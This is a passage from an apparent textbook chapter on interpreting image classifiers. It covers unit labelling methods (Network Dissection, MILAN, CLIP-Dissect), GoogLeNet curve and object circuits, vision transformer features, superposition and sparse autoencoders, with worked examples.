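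The program then makes a mask for each unit. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every photograph. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold. Finally, it compares the unit's mask with each concept's mask by intersection over union (IoU), added up over the whole collection:

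IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

Suppose a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels, people outlined 30,000 pixels of dog, and 5,000 pixels are in both. The IoU for "dog" is 5,000 / (10,000 + 30,000 − 5,000), or about 0.14. If people also outlined 4,000 pixels of muzzle and the unit's mask covers 1,500 of them, the IoU for "muzzle" is 1,500 / 12,500 = 0.12. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, and they keep only the label with the highest IoU, so they would record this unit as a dog detector and omit "muzzle".

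The cut-off is lenient. The unit would still count as a dog detector if its mask shared only 1,600 pixels with dogs, although 84% of the mask would then lie outside any dog. But a much stricter cut-off would exclude good detectors of common things, because the unit's mask covers only 0.5% of the area. For a concept that fills a tenth of the area, the highest possible IoU is therefore roughly 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

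*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives counts of interpretable units in all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. In the table, a unit is interpretable if human raters accepted a description another person had written for it. The last column gives the share of those units for which raters also accepted the program's label.

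| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Part, material or scene | Program's label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 6 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 30 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 40 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45 | 71% |

A second group of raters accepted between 76% and 91% of the human descriptions, depending on the layer. The program came closest to people in the last layer and did worst in the first.

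ResNet had detectors for the most distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced detectors for more concepts than training on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street requires recognising several objects. Many units share a label. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG trained on ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, 91 of the 512 units were labelled dog detectors and 193 matched no concept.

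Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the analysis on a VGG-16 trained on scenes, using masks drawn by a segmentation model instead of by people. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit was labelled "airplane", although the training labels included airfields and runways but no airplanes. Its IoU was only 0.09. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had never seen. A threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, which is much better evidence for the label than the IoU alone.

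### Where the labels go wrong

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list. It labeled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Its best match for unit 372 in GoogLeNet's module 3b is "cat", but the unit appears to detect whiskers that point left. The unit's mask overlaps with cats because cats have whiskers. The program could not have found the better label because Broden drops words such as "left" when it merges its sources, so "left front cat leg" becomes "cat" and "leg". The "cat" label is also doubtful because the receptive field in this module is at most 91 pixels wide, too small to cover the whole cat in a close-up.

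The label records a correlation that may not hold in other photographs. Gale and colleagues took the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks and tested them on ImageNet. On average, buses activated the units more than other things did, but for at least one unit, none of the 60 images that activated it most came from a bus class.

Removing a unit tests whether the network uses it. In the VGG-16, Bau and colleagues set the four units that mattered most for "ski resort" to zero. These units had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. This shows that the network uses these units, and the labels make sense for a ski resort. But accuracy would fall just as much if the "snow" unit detected any large white area.

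### Names from language models

MILAN, the method introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes phrases instead of choosing from a list. Its developers took 20,000 units from seven networks and showed people each unit's 15 top-activating images, with the active regions marked. Three people described each unit. The developers then trained one model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for a set of images E, and a small language model to estimate p(d), the probability of that description for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

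log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 for these images and 0.1 in general, while "dog snouts" has a probability of 0.1 for these images and 0.001 in general. The scores are about −1.15 for "animals" and −0.92 for "dog snouts", so MILAN outputs "dog snouts", even though a person would be more likely to write "animals".

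MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones better than Network Dissection's labels did. For an ImageNet ResNet, they scored 0.35 on a standard measure of text similarity, against 0.25 for the labels. MILAN also makes odd mistakes, such as naming one unit "noodle dishes" when its images included brass instruments, and another "athletes" when it responded to the crowd behind them. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN depends on a purpose-made set of human descriptions, which limits its use for other kinds of image.

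Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect names units without such descriptions. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph. It then records the unit's average activation on each photograph and picks the word that fits the unit's most activating photographs unusually well. Naming the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes, compared with over four hours for Network Dissection.

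Automatic naming can still confuse a visual property with the things that often have it. CLIP-Dissect labeled one unit "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. People describing the second unit made the same mistake. Researchers now use language models to name SAE features too, and those names need the same scrutiny.

### Testing a name

Each unit in a classifier's final layer computes the logit of a class, so its correct name is known. When Oikarinen and Weng let CLIP-Dissect choose from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, it named 95% of these units correctly. This was an especially easy test, because the units had been trained to match those names. For hidden units, they asked people to rate how well each name fitted the unit's ten top-activating images. The names averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for names drawn at random,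 which suggests that some raters were generous.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that tests of this kind have a worse flaw. For example, a unit might be shown six photographs, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and be active only for the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed name | Active images that fit the name | Images fitting the name that are active | IoU |
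|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

A rater who sees only the active images will accept "animal" as readily as "pet". To test such measures more generally, Oikarinen and colleagues started with correct concept labels and either removed many of them or added wrong ones. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 measures they tried passed, and these included IoU and ordinary correlation. Judging a name by the top-activating images alone failed, so the human ratings for both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect do not show whether the names are too broad.

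A unit's description can also be tested by using it to improve a classifier. The MILAN study trained a classifier on photographs of ten classes, with the correct class name printed in a corner of half the photographs. On test photographs printed with random class names, its accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined as responding to text, and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Deleting units chosen without MILAN's descriptions raised it by less than one point.

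Even a name that passes all these tests can be wrong if two features nearly always occur together in the test photographs. To check, one can find or make images that contain one feature without the other. A photograph of a striped shirt would help to decide between "zebra" and "stripes". For unit 372, one could crop a photograph to one of the cat's cheeks and mirror it. A cat detector should respond about equally to both versions, but a detector of left-pointing whiskers should not.

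## What do the successive layers respond to?

Researchers have described the units of GoogLeNet (later called InceptionV1) more closely than those of any other classifier. A team at OpenAI examined all 1,056 channels in the first five layers, using feature visualisations, top-activating images and the weights between layers, and sorted them by hand into families, such as a dozen channels that detect the same pattern at different angles. The families are only a rough guide, because the team studied some channels for months and others for a few minutes, and considered many of the families merely convenient groupings.

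### From edges to object boundaries

Most of the first layer's 64 filters are Gabor filters or colour-contrast filters. A Gabor filter has parallel stripes of alternately positive and negative weights, which fade towards the filter's rim, so it responds to edges at one angle. A colour-contrast filter responds where a colour meets its near-opposite, such as blue next to yellow. Every vision network the team examined starts with these two kinds of filter, but GoogLeNet's are untidier than most. This is probably because the training signal reached the early layers only weakly, as the network is older than batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

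Gabor filters usually come in pairs with opposite signs, and the second layer combines these pairs. Its filters are 1 × 1, so each has a single weight per channel and adds up activations at one position. The hand-made edge filter from the first section gave 570 for an edge from dark to bright and, after the ReLU, 0 for the mirror image. A filter with all the signs reversed does the opposite. A second-layer unit that gives both filters a weight of 1 would have these activations:

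| Patch | Filter | Reversed filter | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark to bright | 570 | 0 | 570 |
| Bright to dark | 0 | 570 | 570 |
| Blank sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit detects the edge whichever side is brighter. With striped Gabor filters, it also tolerates small shifts, because the first filter's sum can swing between positive and negative as an edge slides across the stripes, and the reversed filter is active where the first one is not. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a group of connected units like this, together with the weights between them, a circuit. If we know what the earlier units respond to, the weights show how a later unit combines them.

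The third layer has 3 × 3 filters, so it can combine edges at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its 192 channels detect lines, responding more strongly to one long line than to a striped pattern. Others detect corners or tiny curves, and one detects a tiny circle. In the feature visualisations, the curves consist of short straight pieces, each at a slightly different angle from the last. Many of the remaining channels respond to colours or to textures such as hatching.

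In module 3a, where receptive fields are up to 59 pixels wide, detectors for larger curves, triangles and small circles appear. One circle detector has positive weights for the third layer's tiny circle and tiny curves, with the curve weights arranged in a ring so that each curve has to be in the right place. Some similar units respond to eyes. Another circuit detects the absence of colour. Nearly all its large weights are negative and come from colour units, so any colour lowers the activation and a black-and-white patch leaves it high.

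Curves and circles are easy to predict, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in module 3a that the team had not expected. They respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as where a hummingbird's head feathers meet an out-of-focus background. Their most important inputs come from two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. A detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" has positive weights for the fine group on the left and negative ones on the right, and the reverse for the smooth group. All the detectors whose weights the study displays use these same two groups but arrange the weights differently.

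In photographs, a change from sharp to blurred often marks the edge of an object. Of the 20 units in module 3b most strongly connected to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One of them responds to vertical boundaries and has positive weights both for detectors with the sharp side on the left and for those with it on the right. It therefore responds whichever side is in focus, much as the second layer responds to an edge whichever side is brighter. The unit also has strong weights for ordinary edges, changes of colour and the ends of lines.

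Module 3b also has units that respond to spirals, S-shapes, partings in fur and, crudely, small heads. But many of its 480 channels are hard to describe. Some respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other things, and they can't be described simply in terms of lines or textures either.

### Do the curve detectors really detect curves?

The names given to units in this section depend heavily on pictures and top-activating images. Gale and colleagues' monarch butterfly unit stayed at zero for 72 photographs of monarchs, which is a reason to distrust names given that way. Researchers have checked curve detectors most thoroughly. Module 3b has ten of them, and each responds to curves at a particular angle with a radius of around 60 pixels.

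Feature visualisation produces curves for all of these units, even with a term that rewards variety. To test one of them, unit 379, on photographs, a member of the team labelled more than 800 image crops by hand without looking at the activations. The crops that activated the unit strongly were almost all curves at the right angle. But strong activations are very rare, and most curves in the dataset seemed to produce a weak activation or none. This is uncomfortably close to what Gale and colleagues found.

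The team replied that weak activations contribute little to later layers, so each image should count in proportion to its activation. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. The team also found that many of the other images contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. Still, 55% is only slightly more than half, and the case that unit 379 detects curves depends more on the experiments with rotated and drawn images.

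When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, that detector's activation faded and the detector for the next angle became more active. Together, the detectors cover nearly all angles, and some units that respond to curves at two angles help fill the gaps.

Drawings allow finer control because researchers can set the angle, radius and colour of a curve separately. Some plain drawn curves activated the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded to an angle when one of its arms ran in the direction of the curve they respond to most, and the response grew stronger as the researchers rounded off the corner. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could make the activation drop sharply, so the units detect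 curves, but less reliably than a person would.

All of this evidence concerns inputs and outputs, and the weights are an independent check on it. The connection from an early curve detector to a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights. Where the two prefer similar angles, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short curves at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights at the same points. Units in later layers that respond to circles and spirals have positive weights for curve detectors in the places one would expect.

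For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, without training, to detect curves by the method they had inferred from GoogLeNet's weights. Across a range of radii and angles, the hand-made units had roughly the same activations as GoogLeNet's curve detectors. If the researchers had misread the weights, the activations would probably not have matched. The comparison used drawn curves, though, and GoogLeNet's detectors also have many small weights that nobody has explained. Olah and colleagues accept that something other than a curve might occasionally activate the detectors.

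Curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The cause is unknown, but it could be the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces in the training photographs, or a side effect of the way the circuit works.

The team expected to spend a week on this family but spent months. Nobody has checked most of GoogLeNet's channels in similar detail, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists understanding the network on a larger scale as future work.

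### From parts to whole objects

After module 3b, another pooling step widens the receptive fields, and parts of objects start to appear in the pictures. The examples below come from *Feature Visualization*, and the receptive field sizes continue the calculation from the first section.

| Module | Receptive field (pixels across) | Examples of what units respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 4a | 171 | bookshelves, dog eyes, text and rivets, birds |
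| 4b | 235 | architecture, fluffy rope, trees, billiard balls |
| 4c | 299 | palm trees, wheels, dogs on a leash, houses |
| 4d | 363 | dog snouts, primates, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | 427 | turtle shells, ice cream and bread, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | 587 | candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | 715 | few units with a clear description |

No sharp line separates shape detectors from object detectors. Unit 406 in module 4a looks like another curve detector, but it also responds at other angles. The images that activate it most show the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explains the extra responses. The unit could be called a curve detector, a tilted-circle detector or a cup detector, and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

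Some units also start to respond to objects together with things that often accompany them. One unit in module 4b responds to trees with sky behind them and ground in front, and some units in module 4c respond only to dogs on a leash.

The car detector in module 4c is an example of a circuit that detects a whole object. It has positive weights for units in the previous layer that detect car windows, car bodies and wheels. The positive weights are in the upper part of the grid for windows and in the lower part for wheels. The unit therefore responds to how the parts are arranged as well as which parts are present, so an overturned car should activate it less than an upright one.

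The circuit for dogs' heads is more elaborate. Over three layers, one set of units detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right, with negative weights between the two sets. A later unit has positive weights for both and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because a unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. Some weights bypass these two sets, so a jumble may still have some effect. A later section covers the dispute over how much GoogLeNet and other classifiers depend on arrangement as opposed to texture.

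The labels in the table also become less complete in deeper layers. The turtle-shell unit responds to fretted instruments too, and the sombrero unit responds to satellite dishes. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its response to cars over several units that mostly detect dogs. The next section covers units that respond to unrelated things.

The last module, 5b, is the hardest to interpret. *Feature Visualization* describes its pictures of the module's units as "mostly nonsensical collages", and most of the units do not seem to match any particular idea. GoogLeNet computes its logits from this module, so anyone can rank the units by their contribution to the "Siberian husky" logit, but the top units may be hard to describe.

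### How general is the sequence?

Other convolutional networks follow much the same order. The Network Dissection counts in the last section showed fewer colour detectors and more object detectors in the deeper layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and also in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports the detectors it is named after in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the other networks whose weights the researchers examined, the detectors again combined a fine-texture component with a smooth one.

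Showing that different networks generally learn the same features is harder. A unit for fur and a unit for dogs' bodies activate similarly on most photographs, so a high correlation between units in two networks does not prove that they detect the same feature. Olah and colleagues described their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal, and the best-documented matches are all in early layers.

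Small receptive fields could also explain why edges come before objects. In a convolutional network, a unit in the first layer receives input from only a few pixels, so it could not detect a dog's head even if that would lower the loss. Vision transformers are a better test, because attention connects every patch to every other from the first layer. If edges still came first in transformers, small receptive fields could not be the only reason.

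Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, made the first large set of feature visualisations for transformers. The method produced only speckle for the vectors that attention uses to compute its weights, but it worked on the feed-forward step, which follows attention in each layer and processes each patch's vector separately. That step expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and they suggest that the larger size keeps different features separate. From early to late layers, the pictures progressed from edges and textures to parts and then whole objects, as in GoogLeNet.

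Ghiasi and colleagues also found that each patch's vector mostly represents its own part of the photograph, although the design doesn't require this. In a picture of a lizard on a gravel road, a "gravel" unit in the fifth layer was active at the patches of gravel but not at the lizard. Only the last layer mixes the information from all the patches together. After that layer, applying the final classifier to a single patch's vector still gave the right ImageNet label 75.8% of the time on average, compared with 84.2% for the normal method.

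In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) measured this sequence in four transformers. They used CLIP-Dissect to name the units in all twelve layers, then sorted the names into categories. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials peaked in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. The names also became more varied. In the first layer of one network, 19 units were named "green", whereas in late layers a name seldom occurred more than twice. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend, but with more texture in its middle layers than the transformers had.

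The method limited what Dorszewski and colleagues could find. They kept only names with an above-average score for their layer, which left out more than half the units. Their categories include colours, textures and objects but nothing for lines or shapes. English has few common words for a curve at a particular angle, so they would have missed a whole layer of curve detectors if a transformer had one.

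Transformers do detect curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports on about 6,600 SAE features from three transformers, which the researchers described and sorted by hand. They drew curves at different angles, as the OpenAI team had done, and found SAE features that each responded to one angle and together covered the full range. They also traced how one of these curve features was built. Colour-contrast detectors fed a line detector, which fed a simple curve detector, and the line and simple curve detectors both fed a more complex one. This order is similar to GoogLeNet's. The connections are less certain than those in GoogLeNet because they are estimated from gradients and averaged over all patches, whereas the OpenAI researchers could read the weights between GoogLeNet's layers directly.

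The same study followed a photograph of a Granny Smith apple through one transformer, whose layers are numbered from zero. Up to layer 5, the most important SAE features responded to green. Features that responded to round shapes joined them at layer 6, and features that responded to round fruit joined at layer 8. In layer 9, a feature appeared that was active only for Granny Smiths.

Some findings have no match in GoogLeNet's families. Because each patch's vector encodes its position, some early SAE features respond to a position, such as one row or column of patches, whatever the picture contains. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes one that is active at the last patch of every row. Patch boundaries can also affect detection. An early detector for L-shaped corners responds when the corner fits inside one patch but fails when it falls across several. Convolutional filters have much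 less of this problem because they slide over the picture in small steps.

In vision transformers, the middle layers were the hardest for people to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* mentions SAE features for vanishing points and for the gap between two objects, which annotators needed a lot of effort to recognise. In GoogLeNet, the last layer is the hardest to interpret. The comparison is loose, because one study looked at SAE features and the other at single units, but describing either network as a steady progression from simple to meaningful features oversimplifies it.

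In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so early information can survive to the end. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it does in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute for the feed-forward steps. It predicts each step's output from a small number of active features in the same layer and all earlier layers. The prediction is a sum with one term per layer, which shows how much each layer contributes.

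For the patches, each layer's output came mostly from features in that same layer. The first layer still contributed something at every depth, perhaps because information about edges and textures persists. The network gets its class scores from the final state of the extra vector. Many layers contributed to that state, and several early layers contributed at least as much as the last layer.

These shares describe the substitute, so they are reliable only to the extent that it matches the original. The match is very close for the extra vector. On 100 ImageNet classes, a CLIP transformer had an accuracy of 80.4%, and 80.9% when the transcoder replaced the feed-forward steps for that vector in every layer. When it replaced them for all the patches too, accuracy fell to 68.9%, so the results for patches are less reliable. A direct test also supported the shares for the last layer. Deleting the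 largest of the twelve layers' contributions lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four largest left it at 80.6%.

Ghiasi and colleagues had concluded that the extra vector collects its information mostly in the last layer. When they kept the vector apart from the patches until that layer, the network still classified 78.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, down from 84.2%. The two groups studied different networks and different questions. Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether the vector needs the earlier layers, while Chatzoudis and colleagues measured where its content normally comes from. Both results can hold if the vector usually gathers information throughout the network but can collect most of it from the patches at the end.

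## Does each unit stand for one thing?

Unit 55 in GoogLeNet's module 4e responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* used the diversity term to generate pictures for this unit, and they show cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rule out a subtle shared property because the pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bodies.

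Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A unit can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. One unit in module 5a responds to many kinds of ball, and the dog-head unit from the last section responds to heads facing either way, but a few words describe everything that activates each one.

Polysemantic units make a network's weights hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible links, and nobody can examine them separately. The final layer has the same problem. If unit 417 responds to both dog fur and trumpets, we can know that it added 1.5 to the "Siberian husky" logit without knowing which of the two was in the photograph.

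### Superposition

Training can produce polysemantic units even when the network has already learned to separate two things. GoogLeNet separates cars from dogs in module 4c, then spreads its response to cars over dog detectors in the next layer. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them by the combination of active units.

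The superposition hypothesis, which generalises this, is that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own combination of activations. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others, a drawback called interference.

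Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They generated lists of 20 numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature, and trained a small network to compress each list into 5 numbers and then restore it. If s is the list, W the weights and c a list of constants, the restored list is

s′ = ReLU(WᵀWs + c)

When the features were always present, the network kept only the five most important. When they were rare, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features exactly opposite directions.

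A pair like this needs only one number, h = s₁ − s₂, and the network restores the two features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly restores 0.8 and 0. If the second is also present, with strength 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network wrongly restores 0.3 and 0. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of images, both occur in only one image in 10,000, while dropping one of the features would cause an error in one image in 100. The ReLU is essential because without it the second value in the first case would be −0.8 instead of 0. A version of the network with no ReLU kept only the five most important features, however rare the features were.

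These networks are tiny and their data is artificial. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found applies to real networks. Their toy model makes superposition plausible in GoogLeNet, but it does not prove that superposition explains unit 55.

### Recovering the features

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features: dogs as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and boats as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is active for dogs and boats, and the second for cars and boats, so both units are polysemantic.

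A photograph that produces the activations (0.7, 0.7) may show a boat, or it may show a dog and a car, each with strength 0.7. Both readings give the same activations, so we can't tell from the activations alone which is correct. But if most photographs contain only a few of the features that a network can detect, the boat is the better guess because it requires fewer features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this preference to a real layer, where nobody knows the directions in advance. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a classifier, leaving the classifier unchanged. In a convolutional network, its input is usually the list a of all the channels' activations at one position of the grid. The encoder turns this list into a longer one, f, and the decoder tries to rebuild a from f:

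f = σ(W_enc(a − b))

â = W_dec f + b

W_enc and W_dec are grids of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a function that sets many entries of f to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer. Researchers call this direction an SAE feature, the matching entry of f its activation, and the full set of directions the dictionary.

One way to keep most of f at zero is an L1 penalty. Here σ is the ReLU, and training minimises

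‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term measures the rebuilding error, and λ sets how strongly activity is penalised. In the example, the penalty is λ × 1 for the boat and λ × 1.4 for the dog and the car together, so it favours the boat. The other common method, top-K, has no penalty and instead keeps the K largest entries of f and sets the others to zero.

For the two-unit layer, suppose the decoder contains the three directions, the encoder multiplies the activations by those same directions, K is 1, and b is zero.

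| Activations | Dog | Car | Boat | Kept | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | Dog | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Car | (0, 1) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 | Boat | (0.69, 0.69) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Boat | (0.98, 0.98) |

The last row could come from a photograph of a dog in front of a car. The SAE rebuilds the activations almost perfectly but gets the content wrong, so a low rebuilding error alone does not show that an SAE has found the right features.

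### What SAEs have found in classifiers

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on the five early layers of GoogLeNet that the OpenAI team had sorted by hand. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. The team had found curve detectors in module 3b, but no unit responded strongly to curves at certain angles. Gorton drew curves at many angles and radii, as the team had done, and measured the SAE features' activations. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to several of the missing angles. The layer already contained information about those angles, but it was spread over several units, so inspecting the units one by one had missed it.

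Gorton's SAE also split one of the units that respond to curves at two angles, mainly into three SAE features. Two of them each responded to one angle, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an SAE error and trained two more SAEs with heavier L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's highest activation fell and those of the other two rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that SAE features depend partly on the penalty weight λ, which the researcher chooses.

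The SAE also split unit 44 in the second layer, which the team had been unable to classify, into SAE features for changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. It split unit 376 in module 3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton checked the SAE features on photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the top, which guards against the kind of mistake that Gale and colleagues exposed with the monarch butterfly unit. But these are selected examples, and Gorton did not try to measure how typical they are.

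*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* continues this work in modules 4a to 4e, with K set to 32 and 16 SAE features for every channel. In module 4b, many SAE features respond to animals that face a certain way or are on one side of the picture. Two of these, for animals facing left and right, feed an animal-face detector in module 4c. That detector feeds SAE features in module 4d for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. The SAE features don't depend equally on all of the layer's units. Those for colours depend largely on channels with 1 × 1 filters, while those for parts of animals depend largely on channels with 5 × 5 filters.

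Both studies trained their SAEs mainly on positions with strong activations, because most positions in a photograph show background and produce weak ones. This saves a lot of computing, but it may make the SAEs worse at describing backgrounds, and so less useful for checking whether a classifier relies on a background such as snow.

SAEs may be even more useful for vision transformers, whose units tend to be more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated SAE features in every layer easier to interpret than single units. One of these features responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

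SAEs were invented to find features that each stand for one thing, but they don't always succeed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained one on the last stage of a convolutional network that identifies types of aircraft. Several of its features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but Sharma also reports that some were polysemantic and that the relevant detail could be located only roughly in the picture.

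### Testing the SAE features

An SAE produces a dictionary from any activations, and people easily see patterns in a row of photographs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the directions or the pattern of activity was fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the network's behaviour, compared with 0.72. The study wasn't about image classifiers, but it casts doubt on any claim about SAE features that depends on such scores alone.

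In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) judged SAEs against descriptions written by people. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. People had recorded 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern, for a set of bird photographs, and had listed the objects in a set of photographs of everyday scenes.

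For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues looked for the SAE feature that was active for the photographs that showed it. They measured how well the two groups of photographs matched with the F1 score, which is twice the number of photographs in both groups divided by the sum of the groups' sizes. Suppose 100 photographs show birds with striped bellies, an SAE feature is active for 80 photographs, and 60 photographs are in both groups. The F1 score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67.

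An SAE sometimes splits one attribute across several SAE features, for example one for striped bellies on small birds and another for striped bellies on large birds. So Klotz and colleagues also matched each attribute with a group of up to three features, counting the group as active if any member was. Their program picks the best match, sets aside the photographs it covers, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. These groups consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

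As with the names of units, a good match can be wrong if two things usually occur together. If most birds with spotted breasts in the collection are thrushes, an SAE feature for thrushes will match "spotted breast" quite well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while the rest of the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the everyday scenes, the generator removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella. People then checked the edited pictures.

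The second score measures whether the matched SAE features respond to the edit. Suppose the edit changes a bird's breast from plain to spotted in 100 image pairs. The features for "spotted" switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. Those for "plain" switch off in 30 and on in 5, a net change of −0.25. The score is the first net change minus the second, or 0.60. An SAE feature for thrushes would add little to the score, because the edit doesn't change the rest of the bird.

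Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 SAE features and four types of SAE. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of images instead of within each image, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each SAE feature, and Matryoshka learns small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| Type | Birds: match with annotations | Birds: response to edits | Everyday scenes: response to edits |
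|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | best at 2,048 | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,000 |
| BatchTopK | best at 512 | follows the match | falls beyond about 1,000 |
| Matryoshka | best at 256 | follows the match | best at 2,048, then level |
| JumpReLU | dips at 256, then rises to 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

In the everyday scenes, larger dictionaries of all four types matched the annotations better, until the improvement levelled off. Larger dictionaries therefore often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits, most clearly for TopK on the birds. The Matryoshka results show that this pattern does not always hold. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

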